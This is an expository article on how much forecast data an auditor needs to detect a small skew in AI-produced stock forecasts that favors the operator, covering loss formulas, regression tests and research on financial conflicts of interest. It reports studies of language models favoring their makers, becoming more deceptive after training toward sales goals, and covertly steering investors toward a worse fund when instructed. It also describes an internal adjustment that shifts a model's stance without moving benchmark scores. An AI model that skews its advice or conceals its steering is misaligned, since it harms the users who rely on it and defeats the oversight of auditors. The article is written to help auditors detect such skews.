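# How much data it takes to detect a small operator-favoring skew in financial forecasts

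## Forecasts, operator exposure and the skew to be measured

Companies that supply financial forecasts often hold positions in the assets they forecast, and they increasingly use AI models to produce the forecasts. An operator-favoring skew is a small average shift in those forecasts in the direction that benefits the company if users believe them. It is hard to detect because asset prices move far more from day to day than any sensible forecast of them.

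Suppose a brokerage holds a large block of one company's shares and wants to sell them to its customers. Each evening its AI model forecasts the stock's return for the next day, which is the percentage change in price from one day's close to the next, and the brokerage's app shows customers the forecast. Traders count small returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a stock that goes from $50.00 to $50.25 has returned 0.5%, or 50 basis points. If the honest expectation for tomorrow, meaning the best average guess that the model's information supports, is a gain of 4 basis points but the app shows 9, customers who buy because of the extra 5 help the brokerage sell its shares.

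### The model and its symbols

The brokerage is the operator, the company or system that supplies the forecasts and may hold positions of its own. Its exposure, written *p*, equals +1 when it gains if users expect a higher return, as it does here, and −1 when it gains if they expect a lower one, as it would if it wanted to buy the shares from its customers cheaply. Write *m* for the honest expectation and *b* for the skew in basis points. The forecast *f* is then

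*f* = *m* + *b* × *p*

With *m* = 4, *b* = 5 and *p* = +1, the forecast is 4 + 5 = 9. If the brokerage switched to buying, the same skew would make the forecast 4 − 5 = −1, and customers would see a small expected loss. An honest operator has *b* = 0 whatever its position.

An auditor who could see *m* would need very little data, because subtracting *m* from the forecast gives the skew. However, the auditor sees only the forecast and, a day later, the realized return, which is *m* plus that day's surprise, the part nobody foresaw. The forecast error, the realized return minus the forecast, is therefore the surprise minus *b* × *p*. If the stock falls by 130 basis points tomorrow, the brokerage's error is −139 basis points, while an honest forecast's error would have been −134.

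Nobody could pick the 5 out of the 139 by looking. This section assumes that daily surprises have a standard deviation of about 200 basis points, which is a dollar on a $50 stock, while the skew is worth two and a half cents. If surprises follow a normal distribution, the return falls short of an honest forecast on 50 days in 100 and short of the brokerage's forecast on 51. Averaging reduces the noise slowly. If each error is signed so that a positive number means a miss in the operator's favor, the average over a trading year of 252 days still has a standard deviation of 12.6 basis points from chance alone. In about one year out of three, a forecaster with a 5 basis point skew would end with an average below zero, which would look like a skew against the operator.

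### Two ways for an audit to go wrong

An auditor with such an average has to decide whether *b* is zero, and chance can lead her to accuse an honest operator or clear a skewed one. The significance level is the probability of an accusation when there is no skew. She sets it before looking at the data, here at 5%. The test is one-sided, so only a skew in the operator's favor counts as evidence against the operator. Power is the probability that the test detects a skew of a given size when that skew is present, and the usual target is 80%.

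One year of forecasts on one stock illustrates the trade-off between accusing honest operators and missing skewed ones. For a 5% test, the auditor must set her threshold at 20.7 basis points, which an honest operator's average exceeds by chance one year in twenty. With a true skew of 5 basis points, the chance of exceeding the threshold is only about 11%. This is the test's power, and it means the audit misses about nine in ten forecasters with that skew. She could lower the threshold until the audit catches 80% of them, but the threshold would then be below zero and she would accuse two out of three honest operators. Only more data, or less noisy data, reduces both errors together. Because a weak audit usually misses a real skew, a clean result from one is almost no evidence that the operator is honest.

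### Optimism, inaccuracy and skewness

A forecaster can be wrong on average without favoring anyone. For example, a model might overstate every return by 5 basis points, whatever the operator holds. We can add a constant *a* to the equation for this general optimism, so that *f* = *m* + *a* + *b* × *p*, and compare the average errors under the two exposures.

| Forecaster | Average error when *p* = +1 | Average error when *p* = −1 |
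|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic about everything (*a* = 5) | −5 | −5 |
| Skewed toward the operator (*b* = 5) | −5 | +5 |
| Both (*a* = 5, *b* = 5) | −10 | 0 |

The skew is half the gap between the two columns. If an operator is always on the selling side, there is data only for the *p* = +1 column, which is not enough to tell optimism from self-interest.

The distinction matters in practice because language models lean optimistic. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast returns on S&P 500 stocks using only information available at the decision date. Three frontier models predicted gains on 69 to 70% of the tasks, while prices rose on 51%. The paper kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time supported the later price move, so the figures describe a selected set, but the optimistic lean is clear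 enough. Outside investing, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that an undertaking would succeed and, separately, that it would fail, then checked whether the two answers added up to 100. Fourteen models leaned toward the good outcome. The paper calls its score "Skew", which here would be part of *a*. A brokerage that used one of these models and mostly sold stock to customers would look self-serving on a naive audit.

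Inaccuracy is a separate fault. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper of the Spanish securities regulator, found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information behind models' stock recommendations. Such mistakes make forecasts worse and audits noisier, but they leave *b* at zero unless they happen to line up with the operator's positions. Guo and colleagues also report that the frontier models' forecasts were too small, with a median size of 0.37 to 0.44 of the realized move. Some of that gap is not an error, because when most of a return is unforeseeable, an honest expectation has to be smaller than the move that follows.

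In statistics, skewness is the asymmetry of a probability distribution. A stock that gains a little on most days and occasionally crashes has negative skewness, whether or not its forecasters are honest.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Studies of investment leanings mostly set returns aside and test what a model chooses when the evidence is balanced. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equal numbers of invented buy and sell arguments for each of 427 large US stocks. The expected price move was 5% in every argument. Each model had to choose between buying and selling ten times per stock, with the order of the arguments shuffled. The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell answers, divided by ten. Llama4-Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, and GPT-4.1 scored between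 0.34 and 0.48. Most models showed stronger preferences between buying and selling for the largest companies than for smaller ones, which the researchers attributed to the greater volume of text about famous firms in the training data.

Because these scores omit the sign, a score of 1 can mean ten buys or ten sells. Omitting the sign also makes chance imbalances look like preference. A model that chose buy or sell at random with equal odds would average about 0.25, so the lower scores in the study are weaker evidence of preference than they seem.

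*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports signed scores from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Llama-4-Scout scored +0.62, Qwen3-8B +0.58 and DeepSeek-R1-14B +0.10, while the Gemma and Mistral models scored close to zero. A score of +0.62 means that the model chose to buy about 81% of the time when the evidence favored neither side. Because each score is an average across stocks, a model that scores near zero may still favor buying some stocks and selling others.

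Even the direction of a model's leaning can depend on how the question is asked, so an auditor can't look the leaning up in a published table and subtract it. When Lee and colleagues gave six models opposing arguments, some for following recent price trends and some for betting on a reversal, four significantly preferred the reversal. But in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave a model only a column of past monthly returns, with no company name or date, and its forecasts extrapolated the recent trend.

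A preference for large companies, for buying or for reversals is not in itself a skew toward the operator, because it is the same whoever the operator is and whatever positions it holds. None of these experiments gave the model an operator with a position, so they did not measure *b*.

Two studies come closer because they vary whose interest is at stake. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed bad news about their own maker more favorably than bad news about the other companies. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The estimated effects ranged from 0.036 for OpenAI to 0.148 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean total praise for the maker and total condemnation of everyone else. They say that ordinary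 use would not reveal the pattern and that detecting it takes a sizable statistical test.

In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user says he is thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was another firm. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against its maker, Google. The models may have read the question as one about the named company's own prospects, as some of their reasoning suggested. But two Claude models still leaned toward Anthropic in a second test, where the company appeared only as a tag on a critical tweet and the question was whether any company would reach general AI with language models. This is the closest published result to *b*, though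 the forecast is of an event and not of a return. It also concerns the model's developer. A brokerage that rents the model is a different company with different positions, and a skew toward Anthropic would not help it with its block of shares.

### How a leaning becomes a skew

The skew *b* measures where the forecasts end up, regardless of what anyone intended. Suppose a model adds 10 basis points to its forecasts for large companies and nothing for small ones, a habit picked up from its training text. The operator happens to be selling large-company shares to its customers and buying small-company shares from them, in equal numbers. The average errors are then −10 where *p* = +1 and 0 where *p* = −1, as in the last row of the table, and the skew is 5 basis points even though no one ordered it. A skew could also arise if an operator tried several models and kept the one that earned it the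 most, without asking why.

Training can also produce a skew more directly. If a brokerage rewards its model for revenue, and slightly rosier forecasts sell more of a stock the brokerage wants to unload, training will favor rosier forecasts for that stock. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) has a small example from ordinary sales. A model's original pitch for a phone case made no claim about the material, but after training to win customers, the model described the case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model's rate of deception was 21% before training, 23 to 25% after training toward business goals and 17 to 18% after training toward honesty, while a short run of reinforcement learning made no statistically clear difference. These shifts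 of a few percentage points are about the size one would expect of a skew that goes unnoticed.

An operator could easily introduce a skew. The crudest method is a line of code that adds 5 × *p* to the model's forecast. A subtler method is to alter the model's internal workings. Park and colleagues found that changing a single internal value while the model runs could move its overall stance smoothly between selling and buying, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. At moderate settings, no score on seven standard benchmarks moved by more than 1.6 percentage points, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably not reveal the change. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes a similar adjustment to an internal feature linked to positive sentiment, as a way to reduce optimism in return predictions. Park and colleagues' adjustment shifts the stance on all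 stocks at once. But an operator that shifted the model toward buying when forecasting stocks the operator was selling, and toward selling when forecasting stocks it was buying, would get a skew very close to *b* × *p*.

### What operators must disclose

Existing rules cover parts of this conflict. Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, requires brokers to disclose material facts about conflicts of interest when they recommend a security to a retail customer. Rule 2241 of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, requires a firm to disclose in its research reports when it owns 1% or more of a class of the company's common shares. European Union rules from 2016 set the disclosure threshold for investment recommendations at a net position of 0.5% of the issuer's share capital. Whether a number in an app counts as a recommendation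 or a research report depends on the case.

The SEC had proposed to go further in July 2023, with a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive data analytics, including AI. The rule would have made firms evaluate their conflicts of interest, according to Swan and Appelman's *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025). Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as stopping firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor. The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it said that it does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future action would start from a new proposal. Disclosure based on an ownership threshold shows the public that a firm holds a lot of a stock, but an auditor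 needs the operator's own trading records to determine the sign of *p* on the day of each forecast.

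## Setting the smallest skew worth detecting

An auditor can't work out how many forecasts she needs until she decides how small a skew she wants to catch. No amount of data can show that *b* is exactly zero. The number of forecasts she needs grows with the inverse square of the target, so catching a skew of 1 basis point takes about 25 times as many as catching a skew of 5. She should set the target before she looks at any results. She can base it on what a skew would cost the operator's customers, or on how far conflicted firms have tilted their advice in the past.

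### What a skew costs a customer

One of the brokerage's customers decides each evening what fraction of her wealth, *w*, to hold in the stock the next day. She likes return and dislikes risk, and the standard way to write this is

value = *w* × *m* − ½ × *g* × *w*² × σ²

Here *m* is the honest expectation, σ is the standard deviation of the daily surprise, and *g* is her risk aversion, which sets how much return she would give up to avoid risk. Economists often use values of *g* between 2 and 10. At *g* = 5, she would give up 0.4 basis points a day to eliminate a daily standard deviation of 40 basis points.

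Her best holding is the point where a little more stock adds as much risk penalty as return, which is *w* = *m* / (*g*σ²). With *m* at 4 basis points (0.0004) and σ at 200 (0.02), that is 0.0004 / (5 × 0.02²), or 20% of her wealth. But she sees the app's forecast of 9 basis points instead of *m*, so she puts in 45%. The skew accounts for the extra 25 percentage points, and in general it adds *b* / (*g*σ²) to her holding.

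Plotted against *w*, her value is a parabola with its peak at the best holding. Moving a distance *e* from the peak costs ½ × *g*σ² × *e*², and putting in the extra holding for *e* gives

loss per day = *b*² / (2*g*σ²)

The loss is the same whether the brokerage is selling or buying, because squaring removes the sign of *p*. A skew of 5 basis points costs her 0.625 basis points of her wealth a day, or about 1.6% a year, which is $158 on $10,000.

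An honest forecast would have been worth 0.4 basis points a day to her, but the skewed one is worth −0.225, so she would have done better without the app. A skewed forecast is worse for her than none whenever the skew is larger than the honest expectation, regardless of her risk aversion or the stock's volatility.

The loss would be hard to find in her account statements. While the brokerage is selling, her average return rises from 0.8 to 1.8 basis points a day, because she holds more of a stock with a positive expected return. But her daily standard deviation also rises, from 40 basis points to 90, and the extra return is too small to compensate for the added risk. When the brokerage is buying, the skew makes her hold too little of the stock, and the loss does appear as a lower average return. An auditor who compared customers' average returns before and after the skew began could easily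 conclude that nobody was worse off.

The auditor can also use the formula to work out the target skew from the loss she is willing to tolerate. If customers should lose no more than *L* a day, the target skew is σ × √(2*gL*). A tolerance of 0.25% a year gives a target of 2 basis points, and a tolerance of 1% gives 4. The target also depends on the customer she has in mind, because bolder customers take larger positions and so lose more from the same skew. A 5 basis point skew costs a customer with *g* = 2 3.9% a year, compared with 0.8% at *g* = 10.

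### What the operator gains

The customers' loss grows with the square of the skew, but the operator's gain can grow in proportion to the skew itself. Suppose customers with a total of $10 million follow the app in this way, and the brokerage saves 20 basis points on every dollar of stock it sells to them instead of on the market. With a 5 basis point skew, the brokerage sells them an extra $2.5 million of stock, which saves it $5,000 and costs them $625 a day. With a 1 basis point skew, it sells them an extra $500,000, which saves it a fifth as much, $1,000, but costs them only one twenty-fifth as much, $25 a day. The customers' loss recurs each day they hold the extra stock, so it grows relative to the brokerage's one-time saving.

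Setting the target by harm alone can overlook a skew that is too small to matter much to any one customer but still well worth having for the operator. How much the operator can gain in total without being caught depends on the test.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula describes a customer who believes the forecast completely, adjusts her holding in proportion to it, pays no trading costs and has no effect on the price. Real customers depart from these assumptions in both directions.

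If she believes only half of what the app shows, the skew moves her holding half as far and costs her a quarter as much. If she can't bet against a stock, she is partly protected when the brokerage is buying, because a forecast of −1 makes her sell all her shares but no more. Limits on borrowing matter more when she follows forecasts on many stocks. With twenty stocks whose surprises are unrelated, the formula gives twenty times the loss, but if the brokerage were selling all of them, she would have to add positions worth five times her wealth, which no ordinary account would allow.

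The formula probably understates customers' losses because it leaves out their effect on the price. If thousands of customers buy the same stock on the same morning, they may push its price up and then lose money when it falls back, in addition to the loss from holding too much.

Many people buy only when a forecast looks good enough, rather than adjusting their holdings a little every day. Suppose honest expectations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 basis points, and a customer buys a fixed amount only when the forecast is above 10 basis points, the cost of buying and selling again. With honest forecasts, she would buy on 0.6% of days. With a 5 basis point skew toward buying, she would buy on 10.6% of days, and nearly all of the added trades would fail to cover their costs. She would lose about 0.33 basis points a day, or 0.8% a year, on the amount she trades. A 1 basis point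 skew would cost her about a hundredth of that, rather than the twenty-fifth given by the formula, so she is much better protected against tiny skews than moderate ones.

That protection depends on her threshold matching her real costs. If she buys on any forecast above 5 basis points when trading costs her 10, almost every extra trade loses at least 5. For small skews, her loss then grows roughly in proportion to *b*, so the squared formula understates the harm to customers like her.

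### Investment banks' buy recommendations

The best-known precedent comes from stock analysts. *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) studied recommendations from January 1996 through June 2003. Unlike independent research firms, investment banks earn fees from the companies their analysts write about, for example by helping those companies issue shares. The paper compared abnormal returns, which are returns beyond what broad market movements would explain. Independent firms' buy recommendations outperformed those of investment banks by an average of 3.1 basis points a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year.

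If customers interpret a buy recommendation the same way from either source, this gap is an estimate of *b*. The independent firm doesn't benefit from customers believing one thing or the other, so the gap measures the operator's skew.

The banks' hold and sell recommendations did better than the independents' by 1.8 basis points a day, which is evidence against the banks having worse analysts. A sell recommendation does better when the stock goes on to do worse. A reluctance to downgrade would explain both this result and the weaker performance of the banks' buy recommendations. If a bank keeps a weakening stock on its buy list when an independent firm would move it to hold, the bank's buy list ends up with weaker stocks, and only the really bad ones reach its hold and sell lists.

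The timing fits too. According to *Buying stocks?*, the University of Michigan's press release on the study, the gap was concentrated in the period after the NASDAQ peaked in March 2000, when it averaged 17% a year. In the same period, banks' buy recommendations made after share offerings, where one would expect a conflict of interest to be strongest, trailed the independents' buys by almost 22% a year, or about 8.7 basis points a day. The gap also appeared at banks outside the ten that US regulators had sanctioned over their research.

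This evidence doesn't prove that self-interest produced the whole 3.1. An analyst who is slow to admit a mistake will also leave fading stocks on the buy list, which is general optimism rather than skew. Barber cautioned in UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says* that the study covered a short period and that the gap might not last under different rules. Different kinds of firm also cover different stocks. *The Stock Selection and Performance of Buy-Side Analysts* (Groysberg, Healy and colleagues, 2012) examined an investment firm whose analysts had fewer conflicts than those at banks and brokerages. Before adjusting for the types of stock involved, the firm's buy recommendations trailed those of the banks and brokerages by 5.9% a year. Two kinds of firm can therefore differ by several percentage points without any skew, even in the opposite direction to the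 one skew would produce.

### German banks and their own customers

Barber and colleagues compared firms' recommendations, while *Is proprietary trading detrimental to retail investors?* (Fecht, Hackethal and Karabulut, 2013), a discussion paper of Germany's central bank, looked at what banks sold. German banks report to the central bank every quarter which securities they own and which their retail customers own. The paper used these records from December 2005 to September 2009 for 102 banks with retail customers and large stock holdings. It measured changes in the banks' and the customers' holdings as a share of each company's freely traded stock.

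Customers tended to buy a stock whether their bank was buying or selling it. In the main regression, for every additional euro of a stock that a bank sold, its customers' holdings rose by about 9 cents. The figure was about 7 cents before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and 14 cents afterwards, when stocks had become much harder to sell. For the most easily traded third of stocks, it was close to zero. It looks as if banks used their customers to avoid driving down the price of the stocks they were selling, the same motive as the brokerage with its block of shares.

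The records don't show who sold to whom, so the researchers inferred the transfers and tested several innocent explanations. The pattern remained after they controlled for customers chasing recent winners, copying customers of other banks, or adding to familiar stocks. Market making, in which banks take the other side of their customers' trades, didn't explain it either, because customers were not selling when the banks bought.

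The stocks that appeared to move from banks to customers did badly afterwards, but how badly depends on the comparison. When the researchers pooled all the stocks, the transferred ones returned an average of −4.2% over the next quarter. That matched the other stocks customers already held and was 0.9 percentage points worse than the other stocks customers were buying. When they compared value-weighted portfolios bank by bank, the transferred stocks returned −2.7% and the customers' other holdings −1.7%. That gap is about 1.7 basis points a day over the quarter's 63 trading days. Other versions of the bank-by-bank comparison with customers' holdings and purchases give 1.3 to 2.5 basis points a day.

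It is hard to say how much of this came from the conflict of interest. A bank that sells to its customers only to protect the price has no reason to pick stocks that are about to fall, and the researchers found no evidence that banks were hiding private information. The transfers were concentrated in illiquid stocks, which are hard to sell without moving the price and may have done badly in the crisis whoever held them. The paper adjusts returns for company size, among other things, but not separately for liquidity.

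Finally, the researchers compared customers of 1,169 banks that held stocks of their own with customers of 677 banks that did not. The first group's stock portfolios did worse by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month. The banks differed in other ways, though the researchers note that the banks that held stocks were mostly in cities, where they would expect customers to be more financially sophisticated. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Fecht, Hackethal and Karabulut (2018) conclude that such trading "can, in fact, be detrimental" to retail investors. The 2013 abstract used the words "very detrimental".

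The 9 cents is hard to apply to forecasts because it came almost entirely from banks that managed portfolios on their customers' behalf. At banks without such a service, the figure was near zero. A portfolio manager can put a stock in a customer's account without persuading her, whereas a skewed forecast has an effect only if it changes what she does.

### How far AI advice moves people

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether customers would act on skewed advice from an AI system. They recruited participants online in April and May 2026 and kept 3,700, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played banks or human advisors.

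Each investor decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first provider is better for investments below about 67 units per period and the second is better above that, however the index moves. Picking the wrong provider is therefore clearly a mistake, but an investor who put in all 100 units would end up only about 2% poorer.

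Some investors chose a provider alone, and others first chatted with an advisor, either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant. The researchers randomly picked a provider for the chatbot to promote and told it to steer undecided investors "subtly" toward that provider, never to deviate from it and never to mention the commitment. In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that a participant playing the bank would get a bonus that depended on their choice. Human advisors earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting.

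| Who advised the investor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Other participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisors | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut that share by 29 percentage points, so nearly half of those who would have chosen correctly did not. Among investors for whom the second provider was better, 88% chose correctly on their own and 48% did after talking to a chatbot that promoted the worse fund. Most conversations were a single message from the investor and a reply.

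The chatbot clearly outdid ordinary participants. Its lead over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors spoke to a professional and the difference was not statistically significant when the advisor was promoting the worse fund. The number of messages was about the same, and the types of argument did not explain the chatbot's advantage. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's conversations as more persuasive than the human ones, 6.2 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale, and these ratings accounted for much of the difference. GPT-5 mini was also the model behind the chatbot, but the researchers got similar results when they repeated the ratings with a model from Anthropic.

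Telling investors that the bank had a stake in their choice made no measurable difference. This is some evidence that disclosure won't make customers discount a skewed forecast, but the disclosure was weak. Investors did not know which fund the bank wanted them to pick, so they could not have corrected for the bias. A notice that the brokerage is selling this stock today would be more useful, but the experiment did not test one.

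The results also can't be converted into basis points, because the chatbot recommended a fund and gave reasons for it, while a skewed forecast is just a number that is slightly too high. The experiment makes it plausible that customers follow AI advice closely, as the loss formula requires, but it does not show that anyone would buy more of a stock because an app displayed 9 basis points instead of the correct 4.

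### Choosing a target

For daily stock forecasts aimed at ordinary customers, about 3 basis points is a sensible target. A gap of that size has a precedent, and by the loss formula it would cost a customer who followed the forecasts 0.6% of her wealth a year. Detecting a skew of 1 basis point would take nearly ten times as much data, to guard against a loss of about $6 a year on $10,000. The lower target makes sense mainly when very many customers follow the same forecasts, or when the auditor cares more about the operator's gain than about any one customer's loss. The costs below come from the same formula, with σ at 200 basis points and *g* at 5.

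| Target skew (basis points) | Reason for choosing it | Change in holding, as a share of wealth | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large numbers of customers | 5% | 0.06% |
| 1.7 | Stocks that German banks appeared to pass to customers | 8.5% | 0.18% |
| 2 | Tolerated loss of 0.25% a year | 10% | 0.25% |
| 3.1 | Investment banks' buy recommendations | 15.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | The brokerage in the example | 25% | 1.6% |
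| 8.7 | Investment banks' buys after share offerings | 44% | 4.8% |

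## The test for conditional bias and its basic sample size

To catch a skew of 3 basis points, an auditor needs a test that responds to the operator's exposure and to little else. The oldest standard test of a forecaster ignores exposure altogether. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, plotted outcomes against forecasts and fitted a straight line:

outcome = α + β × forecast + residual

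The Mincer-Zarnowitz test regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks jointly whether the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1, as they are for a good forecaster. An intercept above 0 means that the forecasts are too low by a constant amount, and one below 0 means that they are too high. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

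The test can work with very little data when the bias is large. One forecaster in the 1969 paper predicted average US consumer spending of $287.6 billion for 1953 to 1963, when the actual average was $296.4 billion. That average miss accounted for 76% of the mean squared error, so the bias was about 1.8 times the scatter around it. Eleven annual forecasts were enough to detect it. By contrast, a 5 basis point skew in a daily stock forecast is one fortieth of the scatter.

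### A skew that averages out

Suppose the brokerage sells on half of its days and buys on the other half, independently of the honest expectations, which vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 basis points. A skew of 5 basis points raises half of the forecasts by 5 and lowers the other half by 5, so the average error and the intercept are both zero.

The skew lowers the slope to 4² / (4² + 5²), or 0.39, because it makes forecasts vary more while returns vary no more than before. With enough data an auditor would notice this, but small skews have little effect on the slope. At a skew of 1 basis point the slope is 0.94, and detecting the difference from 1 takes 17 times as many days as a test that uses the operator's exposure. A low slope also doesn't show that the forecasts favor the operator, since an honest forecaster who exaggerates every expectation produces one too. Tests that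 compare squared errors, such as those in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019), are no better here, because a skew of 5 raises the mean squared error only from 40,000 to 40,025.

Opposite errors seem to have canceled out in the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts. The bank sets an inflation target and publishes inflation forecasts, so it has some interest in forecasting a return to the target. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, examined its half-yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2024. For forecasts made three quarters ahead, the average error had a p-value of 0.52, meaning that an unbiased forecaster would have an average error at least that large about half the time. The Mincer-Zarnowitz test gave a p-value of 0.13. They then separated the forecasts by whether inflation was below or above the target when the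 bank made them. The forecasts were too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above, with a joint p-value below 0.01. Forecasts made one quarter ahead had the same pattern.

There were only 25 forecasts at the three-quarter horizon, and the errors kept the same sign for long periods. *Do We Reject Too Often?* shows in simulations that tests of this family reject honest forecasters too often when samples are small and the series changes slowly, so the true p-values are probably higher than the reported ones. The conditional test also doesn't replace the older Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which rejected at the four-quarter horizon when the conditional test did not.

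Seong and Lee used a condition that was known when the bank made each forecast, and an auditor must do the same. Statisticians date recessions after the fact, for example, so even an honest forecaster will look too optimistic in recessions. The auditor should use the operator's exposure at the time of the forecast, not its position at the end of the next day.

### The exposure test and its sample size

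For the brokerage, the auditor calculates *p* × (forecast − return) each day, which is how far the forecast missed in the operator's favor. On the day the stock fell by 130 basis points, the result is +139. If the brokerage had been buying and the app had shown −1, the result would have been −129. Since *p* × *p* is always 1, each day's result is *b* plus a surprise with a mean of zero. She estimates *b* by averaging the results over *n* days.

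If the surprises are independent, this average has a standard deviation of σ / √*n*. An honest operator's average exceeds 1.645 of these standard deviations only 5% of the time, so she puts her threshold there. For a skewed operator to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the skew must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above it. Therefore

*b* = (1.645 + 0.842) × σ / √*n*

and solving for *n* gives

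*n* = 6.18 × σ² / *b*²

With σ at 200 basis points, one stock and a balance of buying and selling days, this is how long she has to wait:

| Skew (basis points) | Trading days needed | Years needed | Power after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 618 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 10 | 2,473 | 9.8 | 81% |
| 5 | 9,892 | 39 | 35% |
| 3 | 27,478 | 109 | 19% |
| 2 | 61,826 | 245 | 13% |
| 1 | about 247,000 | 981 | 8% |

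When applied to a single stock, this test can detect only a very large skew in a forecasting app. With one year of data, the minimum detectable skew is 31 basis points, which would lead customers to make unreasonably large trades. Detecting a skew of 3 basis points, a sensible target, would require about a century of data.

More accurate forecasts would barely reduce the required sample size, *n*, because nearly all of the noise comes from the market. If the app's model added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 basis points, five times the variation in the honest expectations, *n* would rise by only 1%.

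Longer forecasts don't help if the skew builds up at the same rate per day. Over a month of 21 trading days, the skew would be 21 times as large as over one day and the noise about 4.6 times as large, so the auditor would need one twenty-first as many forecasts. But each would take 21 times as long to check.

### When the operator is usually on one side

The simple average works only when buying and selling days balance. Suppose the model overstates every return by 5 basis points and the operator is honest, but *p* is +1 on 90% of days. The errors favor the operator by 5 basis points on those days and disfavor it by 5 on the rest, so the average shows an apparent skew of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 basis points.

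The remedy is a regression with an intercept:

forecast error = *c* − *b* × *p* + surprise

The intercept *c* absorbs the general optimism, and *b* is again half the gap between the average errors under the two exposures. But when 90% of days have the same exposure, the average for the other exposure depends on only a tenth of the days. If *q* is the share of days with *p* = +1, the regression needs 1 / (4*q*(1 − *q*)) times as many days as it would if the two exposures were equally common. This multiplier is 2.8 when *q* is 90%, which raises the 39 years needed to detect a 5 basis point skew to 109. It is 25 when *q* is 99%.

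An operator that only sells may still have days with no position, which the auditor can enter as *p* = 0. If those days make up half of the sample, she needs four times as many days in total as in the balanced case, because the gap between the two groups is *b* instead of 2*b*.

### Honest operators who fail the test

A significant result means that the forecast errors varied with the operator's exposure, which can happen even when the forecasts are honest.

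The most common false positive probably arises when forecasts are overconfident and the operator trades on them. Suppose the model doubles every expectation, so that it forecasts 8 basis points when the honest figure is 4 and −8 when it is −4. If the operator's positions are unrelated to the forecasts, these errors cancel out on average. But if the operator buys the stock when the forecast is positive and bets against it when the forecast is negative, every error favors its position. If the honest expectations have a standard deviation of 4 basis points, the average error in the operator's favor is 3.2 basis points, which would look like a skew just above the auditor's target.

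She can control for this by adding the forecast itself to the regression:

forecast error = *c* + *k* × forecast − *b* × *p* + surprise

For the model that doubles everything, *k* is −0.5, and nothing remains for *p* to explain. But the control requires more data when *p* is closely correlated with the forecast. If *p* is simply the sign of the forecast, separating the two takes about 2.75 times as many days. The control also shrinks the estimate of a real skew. If the model doubled its expectations and then added 5 × *p*, the coefficient on *p* would be 2.5, and the auditor would have to divide it by 1 + *k* to recover the 5. She does better to leave the control out when the operator's positions clearly have nothing to do with the forecasts, as with a block of shares it inherited from a client.

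The same mechanism can hide a real skew. If a model halves its honest expectations and the operator trades on its forecasts, the forecasts appear skewed against the operator by 1.6 basis points, which would cancel a real skew of the same size in the operator's favor. The signs also reverse if the operator is still building its position, because it then wants the price to stay low on days when it expects a gain.

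The test result is harder to interpret when the operator's traders have information that the forecasting model lacks. If they sell because they expect bad news, the stock tends to fall short of the forecast while *p* is +1, and the test shows a skew. No control based on the forecasts will remove it. The auditor has to find out why the traders sold and decide whether it was honest to keep publishing a forecast that the firm's own traders did not believe. The test may also show a skew when a model that wasn't built to favor the operator keeps missing in one direction after a market break while the operator's position stays the same.

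### Forecasters who fear one kind of mistake more

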